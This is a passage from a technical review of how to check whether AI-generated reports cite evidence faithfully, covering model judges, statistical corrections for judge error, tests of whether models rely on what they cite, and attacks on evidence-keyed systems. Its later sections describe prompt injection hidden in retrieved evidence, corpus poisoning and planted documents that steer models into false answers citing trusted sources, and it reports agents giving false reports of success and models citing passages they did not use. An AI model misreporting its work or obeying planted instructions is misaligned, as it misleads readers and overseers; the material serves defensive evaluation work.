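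The tool described in citeformer's *Verification* compares each uncited sentence with every source and flags it if any source supports it, so an editor can add the missing citation. It doesn't flag uncited sentences that no source supports, which are usually the more serious problem, so a separate count of all uncited claims is still necessary.

Coverage can also look better than it is if citations are attached to trivial statements. In another example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", the fact the user asked for.

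### Comparing the judges

| Judge | What it usually sees | Known errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | One claim and its records, often cut to a maximum length | Misses changed details and evidence beyond the cut | Low, since it can run on the user's own machine |
| Language model | The claim, the records and written instructions | Avoids "mixed" and "insufficient" verdicts, and can miss many failures | Cents per claim |
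| Person | The claim, the records and anything the person already knows | Misreads passages and disagrees with other people | Highest |

Gao and colleagues' entailment model agreed with human labels on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. citeformer's default entailment model, a download of about 850 MB, reads at most 512 tokens, so it can miss support near the end of a long document. The result also depends on the score citeformer requires to count a claim as supported. The default is 0.5, and 0.7 is recommended for academic work, which will give the same text a lower support rate.

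Entailment models can fail to detect a contradiction in a single number. Abbas and colleagues replaced a date in the retrieved passages with a false one and looked for answers that still gave the original date. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 such answers, and none of the passages it cited contained the date it gave. The entailment model should have rejected all 35, but it gave them a higher average score than the answers that matched their passages (0.329 against 0.214). Across six models, the entailment model separated the two groups no better than chance.

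Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in this test the passages had been changed to disagree, so a simpler explanation is that the entailment model ignored the date. A program that compared the numbers in each claim with those in the cited passage would have rejected all 35 answers, which is a good reason to run number checks before any entailment model.

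*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that, among automatic measures, language models commonly correlated best with human judgement. A model judge needs to see the evidence, but GPT-4o did not see it in Gupta's comparison of credit-card explanations.

Human labels contain errors too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 systems' answers to questions about 36 topics. The judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support. Some judges marked supported sentences as unsupported because they hadn't read the passage carefully, and occasionally judges accepted a passage that gave no support. When another person and another model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

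One person's label is therefore a weak standard for testing a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used three expert annotators for each of its 1,994 samples when it compared 54 model judges. For the access review, two people could label each claim independently and then discuss any they labelled differently.

### Judges that avoid "mixed" and "insufficient"

Some claims have evidence on both sides, or not enough on either. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges use the verdicts meant for these cases. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough evidence. Every judge received the evidence the dataset's annotators had collected, so no search engine could have left out one side. The table shows how often each judge answered "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was one of the other two.

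| Judge | 150 claims with conflicting evidence | 35 claims with insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

The instructions strongly favoured the "conflicting" label. They listed when to use it, told the judge not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three worked examples. When the four labels were described neutrally, the error rate on conflicting claims rose to 59–64% for all four judges.

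The judges had often detected the conflict. Xu asked them separately, without showing their earlier verdicts, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims it had misjudged, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both models quoted a passage for each side. The other two judges failed a validity test for this question, so their answers are hard to interpret.

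No simple remedy worked well. When the judges had to list supporting and opposing evidence before their verdict, errors on conflicting claims fell from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, but rose from 32 to 37 for Mistral. Some of the improvement came from judges labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. In an earlier test with three older models, Xu used a rule to derive the verdict from a model's assessment of each part of the claim. Accuracy on clearly supported or refuted claims fell from 78% to 39%, because the rule didn't distinguish major points from minor ones. A confidence threshold didn't help much, since the older models were almost as confident in these errors as in correct verdicts.

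The exact rates are uncertain because nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels. Still, an evaluation that relies on one model verdict will probably count some claims with mixed evidence as fully supported. Asking a second question about opposing evidence could at least help select claims for a person to review.

### Reporting a support rate

Suppose people check a random sample of 100 claims and find that 92 have full support. The true rate for all the claims could be somewhat higher or lower. A Wilson interval, which Xu and Abbas and colleagues both use, gives a reasonable range. For an observed share p among n claims, it is

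(p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.92 and n = 100, the range is about 85% to 96%. The formula also gives sensible results near the extremes. If all 100 claims had support, the interval would run from 96% to 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give a range of zero width.

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent. But claims from one report share the same records and often the same mistakes, so 100 claims from five reports contain less information than 100 claims from 100 reports. A better estimate of the uncertainty comes from repeatedly resampling whole reports, with all their claims, and measuring how much the rate varies.

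If a model does the judging, its errors also shift the rate. Let θ be the true share of supported claims, q₁ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share p that the judge passes is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

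θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction together with a confidence interval. Suppose a judge passes 90% of claims, accepts 98% of supported ones and rejects 60% of unsupported ones. Then

θ = (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.50/0.58 ≈ 0.86

Out of 1,000 claims, about 862 would have support and 138 would not. The judge would pass 845 of the supported claims and 55 of the unsupported ones, for a total of 900. This 90% pass rate is higher than the true rate of support because the judge wrongly passes 55 unsupported claims but wrongly rejects only 17 supported ones.

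The error rates q₀ and q₁ come from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have also labelled. If the 60% figure came from only 50 unsupported claims, its own 95% interval would be about 46% to 72%, and the corrected support rate could be anywhere from 82% to 89% even if the other numbers were exact. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

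θ = Ȳ + λ(p − p_cal)

Here Ȳ is the support rate people found in the calibration set, p_cal is the share of that set the judge passed, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge's verdicts have little relation to the human labels, λ will be near zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from two reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results for a larger set of 65,704 pairs. To get confidence intervals, they resampled whole papers and varied GPT-5.4's two error rates. They had to assume that those rates were the same throughout the larger set.

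That assumption fails if the calibration claims are easier to judge than the real ones. A judge may reject every claim about a non-existent backup system but accept an unsupported "because their owners left" in a sentence about unused accounts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the calibration set the same way as the sample being measured. It's also sensible to measure the judge's error rates again when a new model starts writing the reports, since its mistakes may be harder to spot.

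A very low reported failure rate can mean that the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that found about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a judge catches 20% of bad claims and never rejects a good one, a reported failure rate of 2% implies a true rate of 10%. Without human labels, a reported rate of zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

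### Support and reliance

A record can support a claim even if the model would have written the claim without it. Wallat and colleagues distinguished support from causal influence in 2024. They define a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. We call the last condition reliance to distinguish it from semantic faithfulness.

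One experiment used Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents and cite them. The researchers took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a different document, and asked the question again. A model that cites the documents it used should not switch its citation to the altered document. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

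Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of the answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

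When the passages were relevant but uncited, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases on four sets of questions. Unlike Wallat and colleagues, Khan and Bhuyan also checked what happened without the added words. This check made no difference for uncited passages, but it completely changed the result for passages that the first answer had already cited elsewhere. The model cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in its new answer, but it had cited all of them before the change. The earlier figure of 55% came from similar passages, so it may be misleading.

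The researchers also tested three search agents trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. None had more faithful citations than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. However, all these results can be read another way, because the altered passage contains part of the answer once the researchers add the words, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it.

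Abbas and colleagues' date-substitution test avoids this ambiguity. If a model gives the original date after every passage has been changed, it must have used its memory. This happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally did it more often. The rate also depended on the size of the change, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest model tested reported what the passage said but also objected to the false date. All the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current commercial systems.

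Another approach is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures this separately from whether the answer is correct and whether it cites the expected documents. But the answer may stay the same because another passage contains the same fact or because the model learned it in training. Abbas and colleagues tried to identify answers that came from training by measuring the effect of removing one passage. Their scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

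Tests that remove the cited evidence to see whether the answer changes also need a control that removes something else. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) studied small models that answer questions about videos and cite regions of the picture. Blacking out the cited regions made 9.7% of correct answers wrong, but blacking out random regions of the same size made 4.5% wrong. The cited regions therefore had some influence, though much less than the 9.7% alone suggests. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead changes the activity of individual components inside the model to find which ones affect its citations.

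A reader who only wants to verify a claim can check whether the cited evidence supports it and ignore how the model arrived at it. Whether the model relied on that evidence matters when someone treats the citations as an explanation of a decision, or expects the report to change when the evidence does. In the access review, a developer could change the log retention period in a test copy of LOG-03 from 30 days to 120 and rerun the report. If the model still recommended longer retention, it would not be responding to LOG-03, even though LOG-03 fully supported its original recommendation.

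### Exact quotations with a weak link to the answer

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) shows how a correct answer can come with an accurate quotation that has little to do with it. The study examined what outsiders can infer about a company from its public records. Four language models received the records of sixteen invented companies and answered up to 128 questions about each, such as whether the company was preparing to raise money. They had to answer from the records, quote their evidence exactly, and reply "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient.

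A program checked the quotations. A model judge without the answer key then read the question, the answer and the cited records, and decided whether the citation established the answer. The last two columns cover only correct answers whose quotations were all exact.

| Model | Cited answers with only exact quotations | Citation establishes the answer | The same, with added articles |
|---|---|---|---|
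| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 35 of 54 (65%) | 228 of 253 (90%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 42 of 156 (27%) | 263 of 356 (74%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92% | 27 of 90 (30%) | 189 of 257 (74%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 3 of 98 (3%) | 91 of 190 (48%) |

Many of the weak citations accompanied a correct "no". Most of the companies were not raising money or facing an investigation, but companies rarely publish statements saying so. A model could guess "no", be right, and quote a loosely related sentence about last year's accounts. In the last column, the records also contained 64 articles that plainly stated some of the answers. The citations were much stronger there, so the weak ones were partly a result of asking questions the records couldn't answer.

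The audit measured whether a quotation supported the answer, not whether the model relied on it, but a quotation that doesn't establish the answer can't have been a sufficient reason for it. A second judge agreed with the first on most of a random sample, with a kappa of 0.78 for the original records and 0.89 with the articles. The verdicts were therefore fairly consistent, although two judges can make the same mistake.

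Al Ameen's own system instead extracts facts from the records first and computes an answer from them with a fixed rule, then stores both so that anyone can run the rule again. Of its 45 certified answers that could be scored, 42 were correct. The other three followed from their records but answered a different question from the one asked. The system certified an answer for only 2.6% of all questions, and the language models gave many more correct answers once they had the articles. Al Ameen also suggests testing language models by asking each question again with only the quoted text and counting how many answers no longer follow.

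### Mechanical checks first, then a separate judge

Since programs are better at exact comparisons and models are better at interpreting prose, a sensible evaluation uses both. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Sauron, which grades AI agents' work against a list of criteria, such as whether the Amazon total in a saved budget matches the account data. One model, the investigator, looks for evidence in the saved files and the log of the agent's actions. It submits each piece of evidence as a claim with a type and a locator, which gives the evidence's exact location.

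A separate verifier then handles the claim as follows:

1. It retrieves the content at the locator. If it finds nothing there, it rejects the claim.
2. If the claim is exact, such as a stored goal of $20,000, a program compares it with the stored value.
3. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call judges it. This call sees only the claim and the retrieved content, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
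4. If the claim fails, the investigator receives the reason and can revise it.

The system accepts a verdict on a criterion only if verified claims support it, and it stores those claims as a receipt. A locator serves much the same purpose as an evidence key.

The main test covered 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, from 100 tasks performed by Claude Opus 4.8 as a personal assistant. Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, identified unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the best existing system. It cost about 12 cents per criterion, 23% less than Gandalf. A judge that read only the agent's final response cost about 3 cents per criterion but had an F1 score of 0.65.

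In a second test, the researchers inserted faults into 637 task records and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records. The best alternative, a model judge with the full log in its prompt, detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. Many of the faults were false reports of success, which a judge can miss if it trusts the agent's account.

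The F1 score fell by 0.03 when the researchers removed the separate model call, and by 0.15 when they removed access to the action log. Sending exact claims to the model instead of the program made no measurable difference to accuracy and almost none to cost. Exact claims were rare in this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged them well. A registry of measurements would produce many more of them, and a weaker judge would be more likely to miss a changed number, as the entailment model did with dates.

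Sauron's judgments differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. In all but three cases, the difference came from how the criterion was interpreted, not from what the evidence showed, and in 48 of them Sauron was stricter than the annotators. These figures come from one agent doing one kind of work, and the criteria concerned completed tasks rather than sentences in a report. Anyone who adapts the design to evidence-keyed text would need to remeasure its error rates on a sample of their own claims.

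## Attacks on the registry, the evidence and the checker

Most of the failures described so far are accidents. An attacker might instead plant false evidence, imitate a key or change a report after someone has approved it. Evidence keys stop some of these attacks completely, but only if the software that issues and checks the keys is sound.

### The trust boundary

A trust boundary encloses the parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold. The language model can be outside it, because a membership check rejects PWD-05 whether the model cited it by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The parts in the table must be inside.

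| Part | What an attacker who controlled it could do in the access review |
|---|---|
| Code that produces records | Store a count of 2 under MFA-01 instead of 14 |
| Rule that authorises keys | Let the report cite records that its readers may not see |
| Stored bindings | Make MFA-01 lead to a different record |
| Checker | Pass a claim that cites PWD-05 |
| Software that displays the report | Change a claim after it has passed |

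*Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for scientific arguments by AI agents, takes this division from proof-carrying code, a 1997 idea in which an untrusted producer supplies a program with certificates and a trusted checker verifies them. PRIME's guarantee has the same form. It holds however the agent behaves, but it depends on the runtime recording results faithfully.

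The code that produces evidence records is easy to overlook as a target. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a verifier that lets an AI agent declare a task complete only if recorded evidence supports every required answer. An adapter creates those records from the agent's tool calls. Liu warns that a malicious adapter could fabricate records that agree with one another, and the verifier would accept them.

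*Matoi* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, originally relied on callers to summarise what a workflow would do. A summary with one dependency missing could pass even though the workflow affected an external destination that the summary didn't list. A later version computes the effects itself and accepts only a summary that matches, though a compromised checker would still defeat it.

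In GlucoAgent, the model writes the programs whose output becomes evidence. Sun and colleagues run them in a sandbox without network access or the software that issues references, so a program can't add to the list of valid references. But a program that printed an invented number would still get a reference for it. That reference would identify the program that produced the number but wouldn't show that the number was right.

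### What planted text cannot do

An attacker might edit a document that the access review retrieves, adding a statement that PWD-05 is an approved record of widespread password reuse. The model may repeat this and cite PWD-05, but the claim will fail the check because only the runtime can add a key to the authorised set. *Eureka* (2026), a system for AI-led research, similarly guarantees that text without a valid certificate can't enter its ledger of certified results or remove a result from it, provided the verifiers are sound.

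A rule that exists only in the prompt gives weaker protection than a membership check in code. In the test by Jha and colleagues, GPT-4o mini often broke such a prompt rule when a user insisted on real citations. The check would have rejected every citation from outside the permitted set.

*APEX* (2026) applies the same principle to actions. In its example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, but an attacker has added a different bank account number to the notice. The software takes the account number from the bank's record of the existing payment and uses the notice only for the rent increase, so the planted number can't redirect the money. An attacker could presumably still falsify the increase, since the notice is the only source for it.

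### False content from a legitimate source

An attacker who can edit a source that the registry reads doesn't need to forge a key, because the software will store the false content under a genuine one. A claim that repeats this content accurately will pass both the membership check and an evaluation of support. Researchers call this poisoning. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) lists attacks from 2023 onwards, whose aims have widened from changing answers to include blocking them, manipulating opinions and misleading fact-checkers.

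Planted documents can appear in search results very reliably. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses a pair of documents that work together. Both appeared in the results every time with one search model on two sets of questions, and more than 96% of the time in most settings with two other models. These figures measure retrieval, not how often the answers changed.

The most direct defence is to limit who can write to the sources. For important claims, a sufficiency rule can also require records from two sources with different owners. Computed evidence is harder to poison, because an attacker would have to change the login system or the script that queries it to falsify MFA-01.

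Software can also keep suspicious material out of search results. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) reports an earlier test of a memory system for AI agents that does this without deleting anything. The system retrieved no planted text in the top five results for any of 100 attacked questions, and the attack induced the wrong answer in 1 of 98 cases. Saidi cautions that a test of one fixed attack doesn't show that the system could detect others.

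Poisoned texts can sometimes be traced after an attack. The tracing method in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) had a detection accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 against two kinds of attack, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%. Once a poisoned record has been identified, software can list all the claims that cite it, if every report stores its evidence keys.

### Instructions hidden in evidence

Planted text can also contain instructions for the model, an attack known as prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the evidence and its real instructions as text in the same prompt. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes three experiments with hidden text in files that an AI assistant reads during a digital investigation. The text was meant to change a photograph's label, make the assistant write to a disk, or make it contact an outside service.

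*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested how instruction-like text in logs affects models that sort security alerts. The researchers added the text to fields that an attacker could write, such as command lines, and compared each case with a clean copy. When half of those fields could contain the text, Gemini 4 saw it in 7 cases and a smaller model, flash-lite, saw it in 13. Neither model closed an alert because of it.

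The researchers then put the text in every writable field of the attack's own events. With the text added, Flash-lite closed one alert that it would otherwise have kept open and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 again closed none. About 10% of verdicts flipped anyway, so the single closure could be chance. The researchers call fixed text of this kind a weak test, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to an attacker who adapts the wording.

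If an injection succeeds, the membership check still prevents the model from citing an unauthorised key, but not from leaving out an inconvenient record or misdescribing one. A model that judges whether a record supports a claim reads the same injected instruction and could follow it, whereas a program that compares numbers can't. Software can reduce the risk by giving the models only the fields they need. A count of 14 can't contain an instruction, but a list of account names might if users choose their own names.

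### Look-alike, reused and cross-user keys

A key that differs from MFA-01 by one similar-looking character won't match it in an exact comparison, so the membership check rejects it. The lookalike can still get through if software normalises keys before comparing them, and it can mislead people who read it in a copied report. Restricting keys to a small set of easily distinguished characters helps with both problems.

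A reused key is more dangerous because it matches an authorised one. If every report numbers its evidence from 1, key 3 from yesterday's report is valid today but leads to a different record. GlucoAgent avoids this by including a hash in each reference. The software computes the hash from the identity of the case, the program and its output, so a reference from another case won't match any issued for this one. *Matoi* likewise rejects evidence identifiers copied or taken from another store.

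A hash doesn't control who may read a record, so keys from another user's data also need an access check. The authorised set provides this check if code builds it from the user's verified identity and never from anything the model writes. Saidi's protocol ties each retrieval to the organisation, the user, the user's permissions and the exact request. It also includes a number that the system accepts only once, so an attacker can't replay someone else's request.

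### Changes after approval

A report that was correct when a manager approved it may be wrong by the time it is published if someone edits a claim or replaces a record in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents' actions. Its method checks authorisation again when the action takes effect, ties the approval to one version of the data, and allows each approval to be used only once.

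For the access review, software could hash the approved text together with its keys and the registry version, then recompute the hash just before publication. If someone had changed "14 accounts" to "4 accounts", the two hashes would differ and the report would need a new approval.

### What hashes and signatures prove

That comparison fails if the attacker can also replace the stored hash. Some systems make this harder by linking their records in a hash chain:

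hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the previous hash to the new record. Changing one record changes its hash and every later one, so a reader who kept an old copy of the final hash would notice. But anyone who controls the whole file can change a record and recompute the rest of the chain. For this reason, *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) notes that an unsigned chain doesn't authenticate an untrusted producer.

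A digital signature prevents this rewriting. The producer signs the final hash with a private cryptographic key, which is unrelated to the evidence keys, and readers verify it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can recompute the chain but can't sign the result. Readers must get the public key through a separate channel. Otherwise, as Saidi points out, an attacker could replace both the evidence and the means of verifying it, and the false version would be as consistent as the original.

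A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact content, but neither a signature nor a matching hash shows that the content is true. Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, built a test ledger that was structurally valid but bound to the wrong identity.

Signed evidence may also be incomplete. In *ClaimReceipt*'s comparison, generic signed receipts could not establish any of 12 claims about tests of AI agents because they omitted information the claims depended on.

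Signatures also can't protect against a faulty checker, but a second checker, written independently, gives some protection. Saidi's two verifiers, one in JavaScript and one in Python, gave the same verdict and the same main reason in all 72 test cases. Both could still be wrong if the specification they follow contains an error.

### Misleading claims with valid keys

An attacker can influence what the model writes without altering the registry, keys or signatures. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) measured an attack in which one planted document leads a model to give a false answer and cite a trusted source for it. Six open-weight models answered questions that required several sources. The planted document replaced one of the three sources supplied with each question, and the two that supported the correct answer stayed in place.

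The table gives results for one of two datasets, as shares of all answers. The planted documents contained false statements but no instructions.

| Model | Cites the trusted source without an attack | False answer under attack | False answer citing the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
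| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

Without the attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the attacker's chosen answer 1% of the time. Guo concludes that models that cite more are more vulnerable. The model that almost never cited was immune to the false citations, but the pattern among the others is weak. Of these, Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate of false answers citing the trusted source, even though it cited that source often.

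A membership check would pass every citation in the last column, because the trusted source was among those supplied. A check of whether the source supports the claim should reject them, because the source contains no evidence for the false answer. Guo's model judge rejected most of them, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in answers produced without an attack. Many of these errors involved sentences that named a source but made no claim. Separate claim fields would remove many such sentences, so an evidence-keyed system might have fewer false alarms.

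Guo also objects that checking the cited source can't reveal which source caused the false answer. An investigator would need to know this to remove the planted document, but software can withhold an unsupported claim without knowing its cause.

Guo's defence removes each source in turn and measures how much the model's answer probabilities change. If the model didn't cite the most influential source, the software deletes that source and asks the question again. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced false answers citing the trusted source from 13% to 7%, but wrongly flagged 15% of answers with citations. The planted document was the most influential source in only 5 of the 13 successful attacks, which limits what the method can catch. On models that cite often, it either caught no attacks or had a false-positive rate of 28% to 45%, depending on the threshold.

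The judge also needs protection from persuasive text. It should help to isolate the judge from the first model's reasoning, as Sanayei and colleagues do in Sauron. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, also hide whether the first model presented a quotation as supporting or refuting the claim. When they withheld the relevant evidence, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. That study had no attacker, so a deliberately misleading claim might do more damage.

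### Tests against attackers

VERITYGATE has not been tested against adversarial behaviour. Gupta designed it to catch unintentional errors, and warns that a model with access to the permitted names and numbers could write claims that pass every gate but mislead the reader.

Spivey and Huang simulated attacks on their own comparable system. They wrote a program that proposed the correct action in 512 synthetic cases but cited a non-existent evidence reference each time. The system refused all 512, as any working membership check should. When they removed two of its sixteen rules, it accepted a test case with unsigned data that the full set would have blocked.

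Liu tested a wider range of faults. In the main test, Liu introduced eight faults, one at a time, into each of 36 synthetic tasks. The faults included forged references, evidence about the wrong entity and values altered after retrieval. The verifier declared none of the 288 faulty cases complete. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 of them and rejected 18 of the 36 correct cases.

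Liu designed the faults to exercise known requirements, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Removing individual checks better shows what each contributes. Without the check that recalculates values, all 36 altered values passed, and without the scope check, 12 of 36 cases with the wrong entity or date passed. Removing the check for forged references made no difference, because other checks caught the forgeries. In a follow-up with a live model and three new kinds of fault, the verifier stopped too early in none of 18 trials, compared with 6 of 18 for an existing controller.

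None of these tests put a complete evidence-keyed system up against an attacker who knew the rules and could adapt to them. Guo's attack is closer to what a real adversary might try, but it targeted ordinary retrieval systems with no evidence registry or membership check.
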